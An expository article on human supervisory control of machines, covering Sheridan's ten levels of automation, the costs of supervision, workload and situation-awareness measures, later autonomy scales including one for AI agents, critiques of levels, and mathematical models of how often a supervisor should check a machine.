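# Sheridan's Levels of Automation and the Cost of Human Supervision

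## What human supervisory control is and what it costs

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it while it acts by itself for a time, and intervenes or gives it new instructions when needed. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do the operators of power stations, chemical plants and undersea robots. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea with his students and colleagues from the 1960s onward. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), from the same laboratory, introduced the levels of automation, a ranking of ten ways to divide a decision between person and computer.

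Handing work to a machine saves labour, but someone still has to write the instructions, monitor the machine and be ready to take over. While that person is looking elsewhere, the machine may stand idle or do damage. Supervision cost consists of the supervisor's time and effort, the time the machine spends waiting, and losses from faults that the supervisor misses or handles late.

### Remote hands and signal delays

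In the 1960s, laboratories handled radioactive material with master-slave manipulators. The operator moves a master arm, and a slave arm behind the shielding copies the motion and passes back any resistance it meets. This works well as long as the operator sees and feels the result of each movement immediately.

Over long distances, feedback reaches the operator late. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967) described how operators respond. Instead of moving continuously, they make one short move without feedback, wait a full signal loop to see the result, and then make the next. The method is accurate, but the time to finish a job rises roughly in line with the delay. For an arm on the Moon, the loop takes about 2.6 seconds, so a job of twenty moves includes 52 seconds of waiting, which an operator might tolerate. For Mars, they gave a minimum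 of 188 seconds, which is close to the one-way signal time when the planet is nearest. A full loop would take twice that long, so the same twenty moves would require more than two hours of waiting.

Each command adds one delay, so the remedy was to make each command do more. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could cope with everything on its own, so Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a modest computer next to the remote arm and letting a person give it subgoals. In an example from their laboratory, a gripper has to move block A across a ten-by-ten grid while a wall and block B stand in the way. To find the best route by checking every combination of positions, a computer has to search two million states. If a person first says "move B aside" and then "move A", each search covers only 20,000.

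### Between manual control and full autonomy

Under manual control, a person generates the machine's movements, even if a computer translates the joystick signal into joint angles. A fully autonomous machine gets no direction during the task and must handle every contingency itself. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) places direct and supervisory control at opposite ends of a spectrum of ways to control a remote robot, with shared control in between.

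Supervisory control differs from manual control in where the feedback loop closes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer reads sensors and corrects the machine's actions. In the broad sense, the computer need only process data for display or expand a short command into detailed actions, with or without feedback of its own. The strict sense matters more for the cost of supervision, because a machine that cannot correct itself is hard to leave unattended. The technology can be basic, as in their simplest example, where a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the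 automatic closing.

Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct human control to be faster than more autonomous operation when the delay is short. They expected the best mix of human and machine control to shift toward the machine as the delay grows.

### The five roles, and an arm that unscrews nuts

Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, built a system that illustrates the supervisor's work. Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman* (1979) describes the system, which combines a master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom, a console of special buttons and a small computer. They intended it for undersea work, where pressure makes divers expensive and endangers them. The operator could drive the arm by hand or teach it a routine and let it run.

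Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, instructing (or teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. The supervisor performs all five when the arm takes a nut off a bolt.

Planning means deciding what to delegate to the computer and in what form. The operator wants one routine that works for any nut in any position, so the command list begins with RELATIVE, which makes the computer measure later positions from wherever the hand is when the run starts.

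Teaching the rest takes thirteen more lines. The operator places the hand on a nut, records that position with a button, adds a command to grasp, turns the hand 180 degrees and records the position again. The operator then adds a short pull away from the bolt and a test of the force along that direction. If the force exceeds a threshold, the nut is still on, and the program moves the hand back, opens the jaws and starts over. Otherwise, the nut is free and the routine ends. A second list of five lines drops the nut into a box, and the operator can join the two lists and store them under a single button.

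While the arm works, the operator watches it on television screens, and a pair of arrowheads moves down the command list to mark the line in progress. The computer checks the force on each joint. If the arm hits something, it backs away, sounds an alarm and stops until the operator decides whether to continue.

To intervene, the operator pulls the control stick, and control passes from the computer to the operator. Taking over the master-slave arm is harder than switching off an autopilot. The master arm stays frozen while the computer moves the slave arm, so the two arms are in different positions at takeover, and matching them suddenly would make the slave arm jump. SUPERMAN keeps the offset at first and then shrinks it at a fixed rate, which the operator can speed up. Until the offset is gone, the slave arm does not quite follow the operator's hand.

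Learning is the last step in the cycle. If the routine treats a loosely held nut as free, the operator can step through the list one line at a time, lower the force threshold and save the new version.

Three loops connect the roles. The fastest runs within monitoring, where the supervisor watches and makes small adjustments. A slower one leads from intervening back to instructing, as when the operator stops the arm and gives it a different command. The slowest leads from learning back to planning and may take days. Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report had "trust" where the later list has learning, and Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* adds diagnosing problems as a sixth function. More recently, researchers have applied the five roles to people who supervise AI coding agents.

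### What the laboratory measured

Brooks and Sheridan compared the supervised arm with four kinds of manual control: on-off switches that move one joint direction at a time, a joystick that sets speed, and the master-slave arm with and without force feedback. The six tasks were fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets, turning a valve and digging. Operators watched through one or two camera views and repeated each condition five times.

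A complete design would have needed 1,120 runs. The experimenters cut it to 680 by calculating some of the supervised times. They wrote the duration of a supervised task as

T = tᵢ + tₚ

where tᵢ is the time the operator needs to bring the arm to the object and start the routine, and tₚ is the time the computer needs to carry it out. As tₚ hardly varies, they could time people finding the nut by hand and add the computer's share. The supervised results for the nut and the valve are therefore sums, not timed runs of the whole task.

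Supervisory control beat both the switches and the joystick on every task, but it rarely beat the master-slave arm with force feedback. In sorting and digging, even the master-slave arm without force feedback was faster than supervisory control. The largest gains came in fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button, and untrained operators gained more than trained ones.

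Errors mostly fell as well. Brooks and Sheridan's later paper on the same test, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, reported lower error rates under supervision in all cases. The 1979 report, however, shows that errors in fetching tools with the force-feedback arm were only slightly more common without supervision, a difference that was probably not statistically significant. For digging, it reports fewer errors under supervision except in comparison with master-slave control. Supervision also introduced a new kind of error, in which operators sorting blocks in quick succession pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket.

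Only seven people took part: Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice, four trained operators and two novices. Each of the first four tasks had only three participants, and Brooks alone did the valve and digging tasks. The comparison was also a hard test for supervisory control because it involved no signal delay. SUPERMAN could impose a delay of up to six seconds, but the delay experiments were not ready in time. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested a comparable system with and without a three-second delay and found an advantage for supervisory control in both conditions.

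The formula's most important omission for the question of cost is the time someone spent writing and testing the command list, which neither tᵢ nor tₚ includes. If that takes an hour and each run then saves thirty seconds, it takes 120 runs to recover the time. Brooks and Sheridan knew their measurements were incomplete. They had adopted three existing criteria for judging a manipulator, which were effectiveness, quality and cost of control (the resources applied), but they measured only the first two for lack of time.

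### The parts of supervision cost

The arm is simple enough to show where those resources go.

| Part of the cost | With the nut-removing arm | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time instructing | Writing, testing and correcting the command list; placing the hand on each nut | Person-minutes per routine or per task |
| Time watching | Following the arm on the screens | Person-minutes, or share of time spent looking |
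| Time intervening | Pulling the stick, working off the offset, finishing by hand | Takeover time in seconds, then person-minutes of manual work |
| Mental effort | Keeping track of the arm, the nut and the line in progress | Rating points, score on a second task, or a bodily signal such as heart rate |
| Machine time lost waiting | The arm stands still after a collision until the operator responds | Machine-minutes |
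| Missed or late-handled faults | A dropped nut, a bent gripper | Errors per run, money, injuries |

Takeover time here means the time from a request or need to intervene until the person has control. Wait time is the time a machine loses because its supervisor is busy elsewhere or has not noticed that it needs help.

The costs in the table can't be added into a single total. A wage converts person-minutes into money, and a ship's daily rate does the same for an undersea arm's idle time, but a rating of mental effort has no market price. Reducing one cost can also raise another. An operator who watches less will save person-minutes but may miss more faults.

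S. G. McCandlish found such a shift in an early simulation at MIT, which Ferrell and Sheridan report. People had to move a simulated block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could hand parts of the job to automatic subroutines. The total number of commands did not fall at first, and people did worse on the part they still had to do by hand, because they were using the help to make the job easier rather than to improve their score. Their scores improved later. When the subroutines had bugs, people spent time repeatedly calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

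Sheridan and Hennessy generalised the point about checking: how much supervisors check a system depends on how reliable they believe it to be, whatever its true reliability. A supervisor who distrusts a reliable machine wastes time checking it and, past some point, will prefer to do the job by hand. Supervisors can also trust a machine too much, as in an experiment Sheridan and Hennessy cite in which novices let a computer algorithm do a task that they could have done better and faster themselves.

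### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person. Louie, Mohamed and Nejat (2017), in *Human–Robot Interaction for Rehabilitation Robots*, describe it as a hypothetical construct, the cost a person incurs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they ask people to rate it, test how well people perform a second task at the same time, or record signals such as heart rate.

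The usual rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), started from ratings of ten workload-related factors in sixteen experiments, including supervisory control tasks and flight simulations. The final scale has six factors: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The person rates each from 0 to 100, and a high performance score means a poor result.

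In the full procedure the person also goes through all fifteen pairs of factors and picks the one in each pair that matters more to workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

An operator of the arm might rate mental demand 70, frustration 60, effort 50, temporal demand 40, performance 20 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 0. The weighted score is 50, but a plain average of the six ratings is about 42, so two studies can report different workloads for the same answers if only one uses the weights. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared no weighting, a compact version of the weighting and a version close to the original paper form. It concluded that the full procedure yields more insight for a reasonable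 burden, and that the compact version can reduce that burden.

A rating given after the task also hides how workload varied during it. A supervisor who had fifty quiet minutes and one frantic one may report a moderate workload, even though the supervisor's actions in the frantic minute determined whether the machine was lost.

### Measuring situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing, what that means, and what will happen next. For the arm's supervisor, it includes seeing that the hand is turning, understanding that the nut is still on the thread, and expecting another half turn.

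Mica Endsley, an engineer who did much to define situation awareness, developed the standard test of it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s. While people work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays and asks about the current state, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the percentage of answers that match the simulator's record. Unlike a self-rating, the test can identify people who wrongly believe they are well informed. It requires a task that can be paused, which rules out most real operations. It also tests what people hold in memory, so a supervisor who knows exactly which display to consult may still score badly.

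Researchers measure workload and situation awareness separately because one cannot be inferred from the other. The operator who leaves the arm to its routine may rate the workload very low but, when the simulation freezes, not know whether the nut is still on the bolt.

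## Sheridan's ten levels of decision authority and their revisions

Once the operator of the nut-removing arm starts a routine, the computer runs it until the routine ends or the operator pulls the stick. The designers could have divided the work differently, for example by requiring the operator to approve each turn of the nut. Sheridan and Verplank's three-page table lists ten ways to divide the work between operator and computer.

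Most people who cite the levels know them from a shorter list, which appears in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made it the standard version. The table below paraphrases that list and adds a last column derived from the definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does nothing |
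|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Nothing |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Nothing |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out once the person agrees | Nothing |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | The action goes ahead at the deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | The action goes ahead and the person hears of it afterwards |
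| 8 | Acts, and reports only when asked | The action goes ahead and the person does not hear of it |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to report | The action goes ahead and the person may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

Levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan's scale differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 to 7 differ in when the person can refuse, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards.

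### Approval, veto and report

The computer takes over execution at level 5. An air traffic controller with a level 4 aid reads a recommended clearance (an instruction to a pilot) and then speaks it over the radio. At level 5, the controller approves the clearance and the computer transmits it. The controller no longer has to transmit the clearance but still has to judge whether it is right. This change also removes a safeguard, because a controller has to read a clearance to speak it but can press an approval key without reading it. The National Research Council allows for a controller at levels 2 to 4 to send a suggested clearance with a single keystroke, which is hard to distinguish from approving it at level 5.

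Between level 5 and level 6, a supervisor's silence changes from refusal to consent. If the supervisor is busy elsewhere, a level 5 machine loses time waiting, while a level 6 machine carries out its plan, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions an hour, two of them wrong, and checking each takes 12 seconds. A supervisor who checks everything spends 20 minutes an hour at either level 5 or level 6, but at level 6 each check has a deadline. The supervisor can save time at level 6 only by letting some proposals through unchecked. If the supervisor checks a random half and catches every error in it, an average of one wrong action an hour goes ahead. At level 5, the same supervisor would leave 50 proposals waiting and let no errors through. For this supervisor, moving to level 6 therefore reduces waiting but lets more errors through, and whether that is worthwhile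 depends on how much harm delays and errors each cause.

The length of the veto period also matters. In the 1978 table, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the later list allows a restricted time. If the supervisor in the example had only five seconds to object, they could not finish a 12-second check, so a machine nominally at level 6 would effectively operate at level 7.

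At level 7 the computer tells the person about an action only after taking it, so the person can intervene only by repairing the result. This is acceptable when the result is easy to reverse. If a computer moves a file to the wrong folder, the supervisor can move it back in a few seconds, but if an undersea arm drops a nut, the nut may be lost for good. Above level 7, the supervisor may not know that anything needs repair.

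The National Research Council concluded from such differences that automation of the choice of action should be limited to lower levels when uncertainty and risk are high. The consequences are easy to predict when a computer hands an aircraft over from one controller to the next, but less predictable when it sends a clearance to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly.

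### What the short list left out

The original table had three columns. The first described the level, the second listed the functions of the human, and the third listed those of the computer. Arrows ran between the human and computer columns to show which function led to which. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to this version and reproduced level 6 from it. They added reporting functions from level 8 so that one diagram would hold all the basic elements. Without that addition, level 6 looks like this:

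| Human | | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Request options | → | Get options |
| Request a selection | → | Select an action |
| Approve the action | → | Start the action |

The human also depends on the computer, needing the list of options before asking for a selection and a selected action before approving it. The two take turns, with the human going first and the computer last.

Johnson and colleagues noticed that the diagram has no "stop" function, even though level 6 gives the person time to stop the action. The person must therefore be following events while the computer works. They suspect that thinking in orderly sequences of steps led to the omission.

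The human column is the useful one for estimating supervision cost because each entry takes time. If two requests take two seconds each and judging the selected action takes twenty, the supervisor spends 24 seconds on every decision. The later list describes only what the computer does, so readers have to infer the supervisor's tasks.

The short list also left out the original title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Work with the arm involves many such steps. For example, the operator chooses the nut, the computer judges whether it has come free, and the operator decides whether to go on after a collision. Each of these decisions has its own level, so the arm as a whole has no single level. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

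### Four stages instead of one scale

The National Research Council's 1998 report had already begun to split the scale. It kept the ten levels for choosing an action and added a separate scale for information. A system ranks higher on that scale the more it does to raw data, such as filtering or combining the data, checking their sources, or stating how certain they are. The report classed how actions were carried out only as manual or automatic.

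Parasuraman and colleagues extended Sheridan's scale into a model with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a separate level for each stage instead of a single overall level.

A simple aid for air traffic controllers, put together here from functions that the National Research Council describes, shows how a profile works.

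| Stage | What the computer does | What the controller does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Tracks all aircraft, highlights pairs that may come too close and greys out the rest | Can still look at the greyed-out aircraft | High |
| Analysing it | Works out the time to contact for each pair and turns it into a priority score | Judges whether the scores make sense | High |
| Choosing an action | Recommends one change of course | Accepts it, changes it or ignores it | 4 on the ten-level scale |
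| Carrying it out | Nothing | Speaks the clearance to the pilot | Low |

Adding a data link that sends the accepted clearance at the press of a key changes only the last row. The single ten-level scale does not clearly represent that change, because the computer's part in the decision stays the same.

Parasuraman and colleagues first judge each profile by its effects on human performance, mainly on workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking a machine less than its real reliability warrants) and the loss of manual skill. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and adjusts the levels in light of these effects. The designer then checks the design against secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and repeats the process if the design fails any of them.

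Suppose the designer of the controllers' aid considers raising the third stage from level 4 to level 6, with automatic transmission. The controller would have less to do, but might also stop working out conflicts independently and so be slower to spot a bad recommendation. The secondary criteria also count against the change, because a wrong clearance can bring two aircraft together. Handing aircraft over to the next controller is a better candidate for level 6 or 7.

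The model identifies which effects a designer should examine, but it doesn't specify how much loss of situation awareness is acceptable for a given drop in workload. The designer also needs experiments to determine how large the effects would be.

### What one can do with a rank

The ten levels are usually treated as an ordinal scale, on which level 6 ranks above level 5 but the distance between them has no defined size. Researchers can sort designs by level, find the median level, or test whether higher levels go together with faster work. Adding or averaging the numbers is not meaningful, because any other labels in the same order would do equally well.

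Averaging levels can rank two designs differently depending on how the levels are numbered, even when their order stays the same. For example, if design A automates two functions at levels 2 and 8, and design B automates two at levels 4 and 5, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5, so A looks more automated. Adding ten to every label from 4 upward keeps the levels in the same order, but A's levels become 2 and 18, averaging 10, and B's become 14 and 15, averaging 14.5, so B now looks more automated although neither design has changed.

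For the same reason, a company can't use the levels to price supervision. If it saves ten minutes an hour by moving from level 4 to level 5, it can't count on saving another ten by moving to level 6. As in the veto example, the second move may save no time if the supervisor keeps checking everything.

Profiles also cannot always be ranked. One profile is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more, so the controllers' aid is more automated with a data link than without one. But the aid without a data link cannot be ranked against the undersea arm when the arm is used to remove a particular nut. The operator finds the nut on the television screen, judges the situation and decides to remove it, and the arm removes it. The aid is higher at the first three stages, and the arm is higher at the last.

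Researchers who want a single ranking use the degree of automation, which rises with higher levels and with later stages. A computer that chooses an action therefore ranks above one that only analyses information, if both automate their stage to the same extent. The degree of automation cannot rank two systems when one has the higher level and the other the later stage, such as when one does nearly all of the analysis and the other does a small part of the execution. Ranking them would require deciding how much analysis equals how much execution, which the scale does not specify.

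The two systems also fail in different ways. If the aid greys out an important aircraft, the controller may never think about it, whereas an operator whose arm pulls too hard sees the damage on the screen. A combined rank would hide this difference, which matters when deciding what the supervisor should watch.

The levels may not even form a proper ranking. The National Research Council wrote that its scales "are not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations", although it labelled the ends of its own table "high" and "low". Johnson and colleagues object that a computer that only finds the options can have more power than its level suggests if it filters them and the person cannot otherwise know what was available. A level 3 system that shows only three of the available routes may constrain a supervisor more than a level 4 system that recommends one route but shows the full map.

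### Later scales

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, built a scale for tasks whose conditions keep changing. Designers had mostly given each function to either the person or the machine, and intermediate levels offered a way to keep the person involved. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. This allows 81 combinations, and they named ten of them.

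The order of those ten levels is partly a matter of judgement. At level 6, the person and the computer both generate options and both take part in selecting one. At level 7, the person no longer generates options but has sole control over selecting from those the computer generates. Endsley later used a five-step scale in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: manual work, help with implementation, help with decisions, supervisory control and full autonomy. Each function can have its own level, and the level can shift during a task.

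The best-known scale today is J3016, a six-level standard for road vehicles from the engineering association SAE International. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the car controls either speed or steering, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car monitors the road too, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4 the car handles its own failures within a limited set of conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. The largest change for the supervisor comes between levels 2 and 3, when constant watching is no longer required and the main worry becomes how long the driver takes to resume control.

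In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined how much the standard compresses. Kaliardos counts five variables behind the levels: speed control, steering, response to objects and events, what happens after a failure, and whether conditions suit the system. The first three can each run in a normal or a fallback mode, may or may not involve an assessment of conditions, and contain both decisions and actions, which makes 24 functional states. Assigning each state to either the driver or the car would give nearly 17 million possible arrangements. Most would be pointless, but six levels can describe only a tiny part of the rest. The standard also excludes systems such as automatic emergency braking, so a car that brakes by itself in an emergency can still be at level 0.

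For AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks of many steps, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define each level by the role of the user:

- As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over parts of the task.
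- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user is asked only about obstacles and about actions that are risky or that the user specified beforehand.
- As an observer, the user can watch and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the work.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask for permission often. Their scale restores something like the human column of the 1978 scale, but it still groups many decisions under one label. An agent whose user is an approver may need consent before deleting a file (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) but may read other files without reporting it (level 8).

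### Whether levels help designers

Johnson and colleagues make the most far-reaching objection, arguing that the levels focus on how independent the machine is, when designers ought to study how person and machine depend on each other. They separate two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-direction. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient because it can clean a room without help. A self-directed machine is free from outside control, unlike the Mars rovers, which engineers on Earth controlled tightly. A rating of "six out of ten" describes neither property of the machine in their version of level 6. That machine is fully self-sufficient because it can do every part of the task, but it has no self-direction because it acts only at the human's request.

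Johnson and colleagues instead propose writing down what the person and the computer need from each other at each step. Before approving an action, the person needs to know what it is and may also want the reasons for it and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. Some help is optional, such as a warning or a message that the work is running late, and they think this kind of help distinguishes great teams from good ones.

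They test the method on a small change to level 6, in which the computer goes straight from finding options to selecting one without being asked. The table of dependencies shows that the person can no longer steer the selection or see the alternatives. A designer would not learn this from the level number alone, and on the scale the change looks like progress. However, the method takes more work, since someone must repeat the analysis for every important decision in a system.

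Sheridan would probably have accepted part of this criticism. In a 2000 article on dividing work between people and machines, he expressed surprise that others had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The original table supports him, since it covered one decision at a time, listed what each party did, and included a footnote that other variations were possible. Much of the objection therefore concerns what later users made of the list. But Sheridan also co-wrote the 2000 paper that spread the shortened version, so later users are not solely responsible.

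The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised a similar complaint in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It recommended giving up the debate over levels because the debate kept attention on the computer rather than on the joint work of computer and operator. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) reports that the Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. This definition ties autonomy to an action rather than to a whole vehicle, much as the 1978 title did. In place of levels, the Board proposed a three-part framework covering the scope of control at each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander, the changes in control over the course of a mission, and the trade-offs in designing the whole human-machine system.

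The complaint about attention fits the ten-line list better than the four-stage model, in which human performance is the first test of any design. David Kaber, the engineer who worked with Endsley on the 1999 scale, defends levels for a limited purpose in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019). He describes them as a basis for conceptual design, the early phase in which a team outlines who will do what, and adds that detailed design needs accounts of how people respond at each level. On this view, the Board's framework and a set of levels could both be useful at different points in a project.

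Practitioners who tried to work with levels have been less satisfied with them. A working group that reported to the FAA in 2013 found that several airlines had written fixed levels into their rules for pilots and later removed them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer) and the flight management computer on and off in different combinations. These four features alone allow 16 combinations, and there is no natural way to rank using the autopilot without the automatic throttle against the reverse. The airlines' new rules let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. Aircraft certification has never relied on levels. Kaliardos explains that specialists may examine hundreds of functions separately, and a category for the whole aircraft would hide the details they need.

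The oil industry's reaction was blunter. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, recount a 2014 workshop on automated drilling at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented both Sheridan's levels and those of Endsley and Kaber. Chapman asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose". One workshop is thin evidence about an industry, but a technical group had already discussed the levels for five or six meetings when Chapman asked his question.

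Kaber replied, in the opening article of a 2018 journal issue on the subject, that the concept is worth repairing. By Jamieson and Skraaning's summary, he conceded that experiments on levels have produced conflicting results, but he found levels useful and saw no better tool to replace them. He called for finer descriptions of each level and cited SAE's adoption of levels as a sign of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plant simulators, doubt that more detail will help, and they do not think the lack of an alternative justifies keeping a theory that predicts badly. They trace the search for rules on dividing work between people and machines to a 1951 report by Paul Fitts and colleagues, which compared what each does better. In 1985, Price warned that the human performance data these methods required did not exist "and they probably never will".

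The SAE example supports Kaber only in part. The levels gave regulators, engineers and car buyers the common words they needed for different kinds of automated car. Kaliardos grants that the levels may suit this descriptive purpose, which is the standard's stated aim. But their wide adoption doesn't show whether a level predicts how well a driver will supervise the car.

Wickens, another co-author of the 2000 model, defended stages and levels in the same journal issue. He drew on an analysis in which he and three colleagues had ranked the designs in 18 studies by degree of automation and found that human performance changed fairly regularly with rank. If that holds, designers can use the scale to predict whether workload or failure performance will rise or fall, as well as to name designs. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students,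 and that those four show little of the pattern. They accept that levels may predict results for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

They also list decisions that the levels do not cover. A highly automated nuclear plant may have dozens of automatic controllers, and its designers must decide whether the crew should deal with each one or with a single program that communicates with the crew for all of them. They must also decide whether one crew member should handle that communication or everyone should hear it. Both choices affect how much time the crew spends on supervision, and the designers could make either without changing the plant's level of automation.

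## Mathematical models of when a supervisor should look and step in

At every level of automation, a supervisor has to decide how often to check the machine and when to take over. Researchers began to quantify those decisions in the 1960s. The earliest models start from the fact that a person can look at only one place at a time, so a glance at one instrument takes time away from the others.

### How often to look at an instrument

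In 1964 the psychologist John Senders calculated how often a person must look at a moving pointer to know its position at every moment. Senders, Elkind and colleagues restated and tested the calculation in a 1966 report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*. The calculation uses a theorem from communications engineering that a whole signal can be reconstructed from samples taken at least twice per cycle of its highest frequency. If the fastest swing of a pressure gauge, up and back, takes ten seconds, the operator must look at least every five.

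The length of each look depends on how much there is to read. Senders and colleagues wrote it as

D = K log₂(A/E) + C

where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E is the reading error that the task allows, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the dial. Multiplying D by the number of looks per second gives the share of the operator's time that the gauge takes up. Adding the shares for all the gauges gives a workload that a designer can calculate before anyone builds the control room.

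Suppose, as an invented example, that the gauge swings over a range eight times the allowed error, so each look supplies three bits. At 0.1 seconds per bit plus 0.3 seconds of fixed time, a look takes 0.6 seconds, and one look every five seconds uses 12% of the operator's time. Eight such gauges take 96%, so one person cannot follow nine. An operator who looks twice as often as necessary learns less from each look, because the pointer has had less time to move, but still spends the fixed 0.3 seconds each time, so the gauge's share rises from 12% to 18%.

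An operator can miss things well before monitoring takes up 100% of their time. Four of these gauges take up only 48%, but if they need attention at unrelated moments, the operator will be busy with one of the other three about 36% of the times a given gauge needs attention. Senders and colleagues therefore treated the instruments as customers in a queue, and proposed using queueing theory to calculate how long each one waits and how often something important happens in the meantime. Later models of how many machines one person can supervise used the same idea.

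Senders and colleagues concluded that their results "strongly support" the theory's simple predictions about how often people look, how long they look and where they look next. They also pointed out a weakness in the earlier evidence. The theory describes someone who wants to know the pointer's exact position at all times, but the people in the earlier experiment, who watched four independent signals, only had to notice when a pointer strayed too far. The data still fitted the theory because all four signals varied equally strongly and had the same limits, so the faster ones needed proportionally more looks for either task. If one gauge had had a tighter limit, the predicted proportions would have been wrong.

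Most supervisors do what Senders and colleagues call check-reading, which means checking only that a reading is within its limits. They don't care whether the pressure is 61 or 63 as long as it stays below 80. They should look again once the chance that the pointer has left its limits exceeds a threshold, which depends on how burdensome a look is and how much harm an unnoticed excursion would do. The right interval also depends on the last reading, since a gauge at 78 needs another look sooner than a gauge at 60.

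### What a look is worth

In 1970, Sheridan addressed the cost of looking by asking how long a supervisor should wait between looks. At each look, the supervisor also resets the controls using the best information available, which then loses value as the process drifts.

Sheridan worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks using preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for calculating the value of information before getting it. For every reading the instrument might show, the supervisor calculates the best control setting and its value. The supervisor then weights those values by the probability of each reading to get the expected value of looking, and subtracts a penalty for looking. Repeating the calculation for different waiting times shows which interval is best.

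A much simpler case, given here only as an illustration, shows the trade-off. Let each look cost c. Let the machine lose nothing immediately after a look, and let its losses per minute then grow steadily, by s for every minute that passes. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, the looks cost c/T per minute. The loss rate climbs from zero to sT over each interval, so it averages sT/2. The total cost per minute is

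c/T + sT/2

The first term falls as T gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + s/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/s)

With c = 1 and s = 0.5 per minute, the supervisor should look every 2 minutes, at a total cost of 1 per minute. Half of that cost comes from looking and half from losses between looks. Shops use the same square-root formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

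The cost rises slowly near the best interval. Looking every minute or every four minutes costs 1.25 per minute, only a quarter more than the minimum, while looking every 20 minutes costs 5.05.

One can also interpret s in terms of reliability. Suppose the machine develops a fault once every 100 minutes on average, and each fault costs 50 per minute until the supervisor looks and fixes it. After t minutes without a look, the chance that a fault is present is about t/100, so the expected loss is 0.5t per minute, as in the example above. If engineers make the machine four times as reliable, s falls to 0.125 and the best interval doubles to 4 minutes, but the total cost only halves, to 0.50 per minute. In this simple case, supervision cost falls more slowly than the fault rate because someone must keep looking for faults even when they are rare.

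Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people choose the best interval between samples. Participants predicted a smoothly varying random signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined the average cost of sampling with the squared difference between the signal and their control setting. Participants departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they tended to avoid long intervals even when a long interval was best.

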